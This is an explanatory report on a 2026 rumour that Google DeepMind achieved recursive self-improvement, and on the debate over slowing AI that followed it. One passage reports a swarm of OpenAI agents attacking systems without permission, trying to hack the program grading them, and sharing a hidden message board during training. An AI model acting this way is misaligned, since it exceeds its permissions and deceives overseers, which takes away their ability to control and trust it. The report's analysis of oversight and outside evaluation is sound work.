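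### What a straight line can hide

Even an accurate index would measure only the total rate of progress, which depends on computing power, the number of researchers and the difficulty of the remaining problems, as well as help from AI.

Slower growth in computing power could hide a speedup from AI. Suppose half of the usual 0.1 points a month comes from giving models more computing power and half from better methods. If AI speeds up the work on methods by 20 percent, that half rises from 0.05 to 0.06. But if computing power grows more slowly in the same months and contributes only 0.04, the total stays at 0.1. This is possible because Google was short of computing power in 2026. A sudden increase in computing power could also be mistaken for a speedup from AI.

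A gain from AI could also go unnoticed if research problems were getting harder. If Google's progress without AI would have fallen to 0.08 points a month because researchers had already found the easiest improvements, a 25 percent speedup from AI would bring it back to 0.1. Google would be correct to report no acceleration, even though AI was making a substantial difference. The rate would rise above 0.1 only if AI sped up research by more than 25 percent.

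Google's first finding is therefore good evidence against a lasting explosion in its research up to September, but weak evidence against a speedup of 20 or 30 percent, roughly the speedup implied by the coding example. The two findings are easily compatible if AI was saving researchers a fair amount of time on some of their tasks.

### Measurements that would tell us more

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research, and they recommend using several together because none is reliable alone. Google RE-Bench belongs to the first kind on their list, tests of whether AI can do research tasks. Several of the others address weaknesses in Google's four measures:

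| Proposed metric | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Trials that compare people and AI | Measure how much time AI saves on real work |
| How researchers spend their time | Replace the invented 30 percent for coding with a real figure |
| Number of researchers, and how the company divides its computing power | Separate AI's contribution from that of more people and chips |
| AI's use in high-stakes decisions | Reveal whether people still decide what goes into the next model |
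| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Reveal which steps it could take without asking |

The last two would help establish whether Google had a closed loop, but the index can't, because a closed loop wouldn't necessarily speed up progress.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues think companies could track headcount and the division of their computing power relatively easily, and they suggest that outsiders start estimating both from public sources. Because companies may not want competitors to see such figures, the researchers recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only totals for the whole industry.

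Trials would answer the question most directly, though they take more effort. Google could randomly assign some research tasks to people who use its latest agents and similar tasks to people who don't, then compare how long they take and how good the results are. A few hundred tasks might be enough to detect a 20 percent speedup, without waiting 20 months for the index. The trial would still miss gains that depend on a whole laboratory changing how it works, such as thousands of agents running experiments overnight. To measure those, Google would need to compare whole teams, and few research leaders would want their team to go without the agents.

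## What did Google release and say after the post?

In its article of 13 September, 新智元 said that if Google released a Gemini 3.9 Flash three weeks later, Google's self-improvement loop was real. Google does not seem to have released a model with that name. DeepTech lists four new Gemini models for the autumn, all in the Gemini 4 family. Kavukcuoglu announced the first, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, 17 days after the article and 28 days after Gemini 3.8 Flash.

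People could disagree about whether that was a pass. Argon was a bigger step than a 3.9 would have been, and it came within three weeks of the article. But it wasn't a Flash model, and it came more than three weeks after the last one.

Even a 3.9 Flash that arrived on time would have been little evidence of recursive self-improvement. Google had just released two Flash models 20 days apart, and it could have kept up that pace by having several teams work in parallel. According to DeepTech, Kavukcuoglu later said that while one team develops the current Gemini, others are already working on the next two generations. Google may release six models in the year or more it spends preparing one generation.

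Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 3.9 Flash had a 70 percent chance of appearing on time if Google had a closed loop and a 60 percent chance if it did not. A reader who thought a closed loop 10 percent likely should have raised that estimate to 11 percent if the model appeared on time and lowered it to 8 percent if it didn't. Argon couldn't be evidence of a three-week loop either, because Gemini 4 was already in post-training in September.

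A better test would have measured how much each model improved and at what cost. *谷歌又发新模型，Meta AI负责人“挑衅”* ("Google Releases Another New Model, and Meta's AI Chief 'Provokes' It"; 刘, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points more than 3.7 Flash. (The same model stood at 41 when Argon came out, so Artificial Analysis has apparently rescaled the index since.) But 3.8 Flash cost $0.58 per task, about 40 percent more than its predecessor. If the next Flash model had gained five points in two weeks without costing more to run, that would have been a sign of acceleration, though it wouldn't have shown the cause.

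### The four Gemini 4 models

At first Google gave Argon only to a group of cybersecurity defenders. Kavukcuoglu announced its general release on 13 October, and Google had released three more models by 18 November.

| Model | Release | Main use | Standing against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | Coding, office work and cyber defense | First in Text Arena, level with GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index |
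| Carbon | 3 November in California | Hard problems that need long reasoning | Top of the rankings at release |
| Hydrogen | Between Argon and Neon | Fast everyday tasks | No ranking reported |
| Neon | 18 November | Complex coding and business work | Third on Artificial Analysis's index |

*DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* ("DeepMind Chief: AI Is Already Helping to Improve Itself") (羅, 2026) is the source for the main uses of the last three. *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* ("Gemini 4's Stunning Release: Has RSI Been Achieved?") (新智元, 2026) is the source for Argon's standing and also compares costs. Argon averaged $1.99 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored lower.

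Google had caught up. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and had no chance of becoming one again. According to DeepTech, Gemini researchers pinned the report to their desks as motivation and now want SemiAnalysis to retract it. But Carbon made things up more often than before, according to 高 (2026), in *榜单第一，市值暴跌！Gemini 4 Carbon「速成」背后，谷歌一场豪赌* ("First in the Rankings, Market Value Plunges! Google's Big Gamble Behind the 'Crash Course' of Gemini 4 Carbon").

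新智元 asked in its headline about Argon whether Google had achieved RSI, but the evidence in the article is mostly about what the model can do. Argon had rewritten 800,000 lines of Google's kernel code in a safer programming language. The kernel here is the core of an operating system, not one of the small chip programs that AlphaEvolve sped up. Rewriting it is impressive engineering, but it doesn't make the next Gemini smarter. Argon also beat GPT-6 Astra by more than 30 percent on the Vals RSI index. A high score might mean that Argon would be useful for AI research, but it doesn't show how Google built Argon.

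The article also mentions a DeepMind researcher who wrote on X that RSI had arrived, that there was nothing left to teach it, and that it was time to pursue his dream of becoming a barista. He soon deleted the post. 新智元 thought he was probably joking.

The four models Google released in 36 days were variants of one generation, so their pace doesn't by itself show that a self-improvement loop was running. Google could have developed them side by side. It can also make a smaller model quickly by distilling a larger one, which Pichai described in October as one of the company's strengths. Distillation does use one model to help make another, but the smaller model is usually no better than the larger one, only cheaper to run.

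### Brin's roundtable

On Wednesday 14 October, the day after Argon's general release, Google published a roundtable discussion about how it had developed the model, with Sergey Brin among the speakers. 凤凰网科技's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) ("Brin on Gemini 4") retold Business Insider's report of it in Chinese. In that account, Brin said that AI development at Google was speeding up and that researchers and models were now building the next version together. He pointed to the Flash models as evidence and said that the company was starting the RSI loop. He added that by the time anyone watched a video about Argon, Google would already be several models further on.

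Brin claimed that a process had begun, which is a weaker claim than that Google had reached a turning point. 凤凰网科技 attributes the statement that Google "may be approaching" a key moment to Business Insider, not to Brin. People working with models on the next version fits the broad definition of RSI, but it is close to the opposite of a closed loop.

Vihan Jain, who leads recursive self-improvement (RSI) work for Gemini at Google DeepMind, was more excited. He wrote on X that you know the RSI flywheel has shifted into a new gear when your post-training team stops asking for raw chips and starts asking for an Argon quota, which is the amount a team may use the model. Teams evidently wanted Argon's help enough to compete for it, perhaps to write training code, create practice problems or grade answers. But Argon also runs on chips, so part of the change may be in how Google counts the same scarce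 resource. Jain's post gave no figures.

Jain's job is informative too, because Google would hardly put someone in charge of RSI for Gemini unless it was serious about the subject.

Other researchers thought RSI was still to come. In the same week, the AI company Gladstone AI published a report based on interviews with researchers, mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies. Most expected RSI to begin within three to 12 months, according to 凤凰网科技. They may have had a stricter meaning in mind than Brin, such as AI repeatedly helping to build more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described full RSI that way in August and reported that the industry hadn't achieved it.

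### Kavukcuoglu on the podcast

In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu discussed RSI with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, in an episode called *Is Gemini our path to AGI?* He gave the clearest public description of what Google had and hadn't automated.

As DeepTech summarizes it, Kavukcuoglu described model development as a loop. Researchers look for new data, architectures and algorithms, form hypotheses, run experiments, then train candidate models and select among them. The loop would be complete if AI did all of this by itself and the new model then started the next round. Google hasn't reached that point, but AI can already do some of the experiments and training independently. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reports that Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory was still some way from recursive self-improvement.

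AI agents control part of the computing power that Google uses to develop Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu expects their share to grow. The agents choose experiments, manage the budget for them and run them, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. People can still see the agents' reasoning.

Suppose an agent had 1,000 chip-hours to find a better way of mixing training data. It could try 20 mixtures for 20 chip-hours each, then drop the worst 15 and give each of the remaining five another 120. The agent would have decided what was worth testing, and nobody would have had to approve the individual runs. But a person might still have chosen the question, set the limit of 1,000 chip-hours and decided whether to use the winning mixture in Gemini.

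Kavukcuoglu compared Google's research to a funnel, in which many researchers explore methods and the proven methods go into Gemini. The team seems to choose the parts again for each generation, based on the latest results. Schock summed up each Gemini as a one-off built by hand. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google had a machine for producing new models.

Fry asked whether agents that are good at improving one approach could find a better one. AI researchers did this when they switched from recurrent neural networks, which read text one piece at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An agent that only improved recurrent networks might never have made the switch. Kavukcuoglu thought AI could make a discovery like that, but said he hadn't seen it happen. It also remained unclear whether RSI would keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns.

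He thought that full automation would still leave people with decisions to make. Even if Google could press a button to get Gemini 13 and then Gemini 14, somebody would first have to work out what the next model should be able to do.

### The Financial Times interview

The interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November got more attention because it linked RSI to results. According to the newspaper's summary, Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases partly to progress in RSI. Faisal notes that the interview does not quote him using the words "recursive self-improvement" or give a figure for how much RSI had helped.

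Some retellings also strengthen the claim. 羅 writes that the gains were "related to" progress in RSI, while The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) calls RSI a "major factor", and in Faisal's headline it "drove" the releases. A related factor could account for 5 percent of an improvement, but something that drove the improvement should account for most of it. Without Kavukcuoglu's exact words, there is no good reason to prefer the strongest version.

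Much the same is true of the tasks. Faisal writes that AI helps to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models. 羅 lists writing code, designing experiments and analyzing test results. Each list appears where the journalist explains what RSI means, so both are poor evidence of what Kavukcuoglu said Google's own systems were doing.

| Statement | How it reached the public |
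|---|---|
| Gemini is one of the most important tools for building the next Gemini | Quotation from the podcast, in DeepTech's Chinese translation |
| Agents control part of the computing power and run their own experiments | Journalists' summaries of the podcast, which agree |
| Google is still some way from RSI | Schock's summary of the podcast |
| Progress in RSI contributed to recent gains and faster releases | The Financial Times' summary |
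| Google will never give up human oversight completely | The Financial Times' summary |
| "I'm 100 per cent certain that we'll be defining the frontier" | Quotation in the Financial Times |

Within one month, Kavukcuoglu said that RSI had helped and that Google was still some way from it. The two statements are consistent because a company can benefit from progress toward automating its research long before it finishes.

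His statement about oversight was a promise about the future, prompted by the danger of losing control of systems more capable than people. Oversight could mean that a person checks every experiment, or that a person looks at a dashboard once a week and can switch the system off. The second arrangement could coexist with a closed loop. In October, though, Google was closer to the first, at least for code. Google said in its safety report on Argon that people still had to review code changes before they went in, according to 凤凰网科技.

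### Can the October finding and the interviews both be true?

The same report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research. Google published this finding in the same month as Brin's remark that development was speeding up.

Most of the conflict disappears if "RSI" means that AI contributes to building its successors. The October finding was about how fast Google's models were improving, and agents could have run thousands of useful experiments without changing the usual rate of 0.1 points a month on Google's General Capability Index.

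An executive who credits RSI with a large part of the gains, while the total rate of improvement holds steady, is also implying that the company's other research slowed down. That could have happened, since Google was short of chips and had lost senior researchers.

Faster releases are easier to explain, because Google can release models more often without speeding up its research. At 0.1 points a month, its methods would improve by about 0.12 points in the 36 days between the releases of Argon and Neon. Google could put all of that improvement into one new model or spread it over three, each 0.04 points better than the last. Releasing three would make the company look much faster.

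AI could also speed up releases by shortening the time spent testing a finished model and fixing its bugs. If agents cut this from eight weeks to two, customers would get the model six weeks earlier, and the best public Gemini would be about 0.14 points better than it would otherwise be. This gain would come only once. Public models would then improve at the old rate, but they would be six weeks closer to Google's internal ones.

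Kavukcuoglu's remarks fit this possibility. He said the gap between Google's internal and public models had been large before Argon and had narrowed as the new models came out, though it could widen again within two or three months. Some of the improvement the public saw that autumn was therefore probably progress Google had already made internally.

Research may instead have sped up too late to show in the October report. AI was the main author of about 44 percent of code changes in April and 91 percent in September, so models released in September still drew on work from months when AI's share was much lower. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after the release of three models that the report didn't cover. But Argon's announcement and Neon's release were only 49 days apart. Even doubling the speed of research for that whole period would have added only about 0.16 points to the trend. A speedup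 big enough to explain Google's recovery would have had to start earlier, during a period when Google looked for a speedup and found none.

Kavukcuoglu gave a less dramatic explanation for the recovery, crediting research directions his team had chosen around April or May. At about that time, AI was the main author of fewer than half of the laboratory's code changes, though agents may well have helped with the later work.

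Brin's remarks are harder to reconcile with the report than Kavukcuoglu's. Brin's evidence was the Flash models from before Gemini 4, so a later speedup can't explain the difference. The last of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was on the index's normal trend. Brin was right if he meant that Google was releasing models more often. Google's own measurements didn't show that its AI was improving faster than before, although they could have missed a speedup of 20 or 30 percent.

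### What the interviews left out

Google hasn't disclosed which experiments the agents run or what share of its computing power they control. The share matters because 1 percent would be a trial, while 40 percent would have changed how the laboratory works. But it wouldn't measure how useful the agents were. Google would also need to report how many of their experiments led to a change in Gemini, and how this compared with experiments planned by people that used the same number of chips.

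No account of either interview identifies an improvement in Gemini 4 that an agent found. DeepTech and Faisal both use AlphaEvolve to illustrate the benefit instead. It cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent in 2025, more than a year before the releases that RSI supposedly sped up.

Google's leaders had reasons to give RSI a lot of credit. Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and according to Faisal, worries about that spending cut its market value by about half a trillion dollars in a single day. The Information reported that DeepMind's chief strategy officer had already told the Agentic AI Summit that RSI was central to the case for such investments. Brin had been pushing the company toward RSI for months, and Kavukcuoglu had run the laboratory only since August, so both were praising a strategy they were responsible for. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's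 *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described Argon as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays and a leadership shakeup.

The safety report's conclusion was also convenient for Google, because a substantial acceleration would have called for stronger security. But the report included measurements that outsiders could dispute. The executives were probably describing something real, since Kavukcuoglu volunteered that the loop was incomplete, which made his account less impressive. However, they gave no way to judge how much it mattered.

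## How did the rumor spread, and how did it enter the debate about slowing AI down?

Lyra's post reached people who already had reasons to believe it. 新智元 names three X accounts that joined the discussion. ChrisGPT shared the text of a Business Insider story about Sergey Brin's faith in RSI. Elvis, the founder of the AI education group DAIR.AI, called Google's latest Flash release an early result of an RSI flywheel. Chubby speculated about the rumor, then decided it was true after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September that discussed RSI.

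As 新智元 quotes them, the three were connecting a news story, a company blog post and an essay, all of them public, and none had information from inside Google.

### From X to the press

The first article came out less than a day after Lyra's post, and at least four more versions of the story followed on 13 September.

| Outlet | Time (UTC) | Headline, in English | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Андрусяк, on the Ukrainian site Focus | 12 September, 16:02 | Google's AI May Have Created a Smarter Version of Itself | Google may have achieved RSI |
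| cnBeta, on iFeng | 13 September, 06:37 | Google Rumored to Be Close to a "Recursive Self-Improvement" Breakthrough | Google may be close to RSI |
| 新智元, on Sina | 13 September, 08:35 | Has Google DeepMind Already Cracked RSI? | Google may already have RSI, and its blog as good as admits it |
| 新智元, on Wallstreetcn | 13 September, 09:29 | The same | The same |
| 新智元, shortened, on China.com | 13 September, 14:20 | Has DeepMind Crossed the Threshold of Self-Evolution? | Google seems to have got RSI working |

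The outlets meant different things by RSI. Андрусяк introduced it as a theoretical concept that safety researchers study, so her readers learned that Google might have done something no one had done before. cnBeta defined it as AI helping develop stronger models and making later research more efficient. By that definition, "close to" was too cautious, because AlphaEvolve had helped train Gemini more than a year earlier. 新智元's version was the most exciting and had the least evidence behind it. It described AI that rewrites its own training code and cuts development from quarters to weeks or even days.

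Андрусяк kept the two most useful caveats, that Google had made no official claim and that Logan Kilpatrick had replied about the API keys. 新智元 left out the reply, which made Google seem to be hiding something, but it did warn that nobody had verified the screenshot.

cnBeta was the most careful about certainty, but it attributed the rumor only to "market news" and mentioned neither Lyra nor the screenshot. Its readers had about the right amount of doubt and no way to look into the matter themselves.

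新智元's article opens by asking whether Google had got RSI working, while the shortened version on China.com opens by stating that Google "seems" to have done so. The China.com version is spread over four pages, and the first ends with Lentils's joke about smelling fear. In the longer version, the warning about the screenshot comes in the next paragraph, so anyone who read only the first page on China.com missed it.

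Seeing the story in several places gave readers little more reason to believe it than seeing it once. Three of the five versions are the same article, and none of the five names a source for the leak itself other than Lyra and Lentils.

### Was Amodei reacting to Google?

The rumor gained force by coinciding with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that "it is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". He warned that if it went unchecked, people might lose the ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

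Chubby's inference went well beyond those words, which described something that was starting to happen across the industry and didn't single out Google. Amodei evidently didn't mean that anyone had achieved full recursive self-improvement (RSI). In November, Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed up with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps. One of those steps was meant to help "prevent full RSI", in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei probably wouldn't have proposed that step if he thought Google had achieved full RSI two months earlier.

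In the September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI, and neither involves Google, though some people might still suspect that news of a Google breakthrough prompted the essay. The first reason is RSI, and in that passage he links to an essay from OpenAI and a page from Anthropic. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

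The timing makes it unlikely that Dario Amodei's essay calling for an AI slowdown was a reaction to Lyra's post. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the 3,800-word essay was published on Saturday 12 September. Puel (2026) had posted a French version, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* ("Dario Amodei Calls for Slowing the Development of AI (Full Text)"), by 18:04 UTC that day, less than 23 hours after Lyra's post.

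The file name of the essay's preview picture probably narrows the gap further. It contains a code beginning with 6aa53118, and codes of this type usually start with the upload time, given in seconds since the beginning of 1970 and written in base 16. If the code follows that pattern, the picture was uploaded at 11:01:44 UTC on 12 September, about 4 a.m. in California, and someone was preparing the page for publication less than 16 hours after Lyra's post.

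A person can write 3,800 words in 16 hours, since it takes less than eight at 500 words an hour. But the essay also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and a company would rarely decide that overnight because of a four-word post on X.

Amodei was also joining a debate that was already weeks old. His title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed by late July. The letter argued that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the Hugging Face incident then made many people more alarmed. The incident had led to the discovery that OpenAI's models had for months shared what was in effect a message board during training. A few days before Amodei's essay appeared,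 an Anthropic employee had resigned over safety, according to the report that Slashdot quotes.

Amodei could have had a draft ready and published it early because of the rumor. Saturday is an odd day for a major announcement, which is slight evidence for this. He could also have learned about a breakthrough at Google privately before Lyra posted, in which case the hours between the post and his essay wouldn't matter. But nobody has produced evidence for either possibility, and the public events of that summer are enough to explain why he wrote the essay. It would probably have appeared that month whether or not Google had achieved anything new, so it adds almost nothing to the case for Lyra's hint.

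### What other laboratories had said about RSI

新智元 presented Amodei's statement as a sudden announcement, but Anthropic had already written at length in June about AI building itself. *RSI Is the New AGI* shows a chart from Anthropic's report in which code per person rises to eight times its earlier level by 2026. That doesn't mean eight times as much progress, since people may write longer programs or try more things that fail when code is easier to produce. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote that RSI had not yet been achieved but could arrive before institutions were prepared for it.

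新智元 reports that OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could help post-train a smaller model, but doesn't describe how the model and the researchers divided the work. If people chose the goal and approved the result, AI helped with a whole task, or perhaps completed it, but the process wasn't a closed loop. The improvement also went into a smaller model, which may not have been useful for building Sol's successor.

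In early September, before Lyra's post, OpenAI published a report on how its researchers use coding agents, along with *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison called the occasion "RSI day at OpenAI" and joked that RSI was the company's new AGI. One of the two pieces used the abbreviation without explaining it. Amodei linked to *An Alien Mind* when he wrote "across the industry".

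By the time Amodei wrote that AI was starting to help build AI, three leading companies had already described this happening, including Google in its blog post of 2 September. He was right in the broad sense of RSI, but he told readers little that was new. Several executives had used far grander language. Axios reported in August that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and that Elon Musk agreed. The singularity is the point after which AI changes the world too fast for people to predict. In the same article, Axios noted that people still chose the research goals.

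Amodei's claim that AI was advancing drastically faster is harder to extend to the whole industry, because it fits METR's estimate for Anthropic much better than it fits Google's October finding of no significant acceleration. If he had based his claim on a secret breakthrough at Google, Google's own figures should have shown some sign of it.

### The case for outside checks

cnBeta put the rumor and the calls for a slowdown in one story, and concluded that if Google really was close to RSI, the argument about speed and safety might have only just begun. A person who found the rumor plausible could easily agree. Lyra was suggesting that one of the world's largest companies had reached a dangerous milestone, and nobody outside Google could check.

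Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to its work. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can progress unchecked. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

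Under that first step, the evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. A team like that inside Google could have checked Lyra's hint by finding out whether agents were changing Gemini's training and who approved the changes. It might not have been free to tell the public, but it could have told a regulator.

OpenAI responded within hours. On 12 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to cnBeta, OpenAI said the pace of development had been a major topic inside the company for several weeks, so it too had been considering the question before Lyra posted. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Altman expected the shift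 toward safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

By the next morning in India, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chair, had joined them. He wrote on X that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the call as gaining traction. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory, though, and his support did not commit Google to letting evaluators in.

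An unverified claim about Google is a good reason to want outside checks that would provide better information about the company, but a poor reason to slow down research that could, as Amodei himself stresses, help cure diseases. Supporters of a slowdown have better arguments, above all the Hugging Face incident, which was investigated and documented. If they relied on Lyra's post and it turned out to be a joke, their case would be weaker.

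### The suspicion about motives

Others thought the leading laboratories wanted rules that would protect them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture, and the accusation predated the rumor. In August, the technology investor David Sacks had accused Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"*).

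cnBeta describes critics who argue that large companies can meet strict rules more easily because they have more money, computing power and lawyers. If complying with a new law cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Open-source projects, which may have no revenue, might have to stop.

Kahn answers that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture, and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This shows that good rules are possible, but a particular proposal could still be bad. Amodei's first step holds up fairly well, because it applies to companies at the frontier and so would spare the start-up in the example, and because Anthropic accepted the burden before any rival had to.

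Amodei's second step is more open to criticism. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products look a lot like a cartel, and Constantin reports that he wants a waiver from American antitrust law to allow this coordination. She adds that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would let the leading developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He means that no company should lose out by being careful, but a small competitor could reasonably read this as a promise that the leaders would stay ahead.

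cnBeta reports that the timing of the rumor and the slowdown calls gave rise to new guesses about competition between the companies. One natural guess is that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow everyone down because Google had overtaken them. This doesn't fit well with the charge of capture. A company that is ahead can protect its lead by freezing the race, but a company that has just fallen behind would be freezing itself in second place. In September Google was still the one trying to catch up. Sacks's version, in which the leaders protect a lead they already have, at least matches the rankings, and it needs no breakthrough at Google.

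The proposal could be sound even if the motives were selfish. Evaluators with real access would find the same problems in a training run whether the company invited them out of conscience or to embarrass its rivals. Motives matter more for the details, such as who counts as a frontier company, who picks the evaluators, and what they may publish.

Häggström attacks Amodei from the opposite side. In September he compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow down to about 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure. Anthropic had promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that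 six more generations of Claude would follow once RSI takes off, so the waits would total 84 days.

A fixed wait has the advantage of slowing a loop proportionally more as the loop speeds up. It would lengthen a 12-week cycle by only a sixth but double a two-week cycle, and no cycle that depended on the newest model could take less than 14 days. However, Anthropic could keep working with its previous model in the meantime, and the promise binds no other company. The wait is also a small enough sacrifice that people who doubted Anthropic's motives in September have little reason to change their minds.
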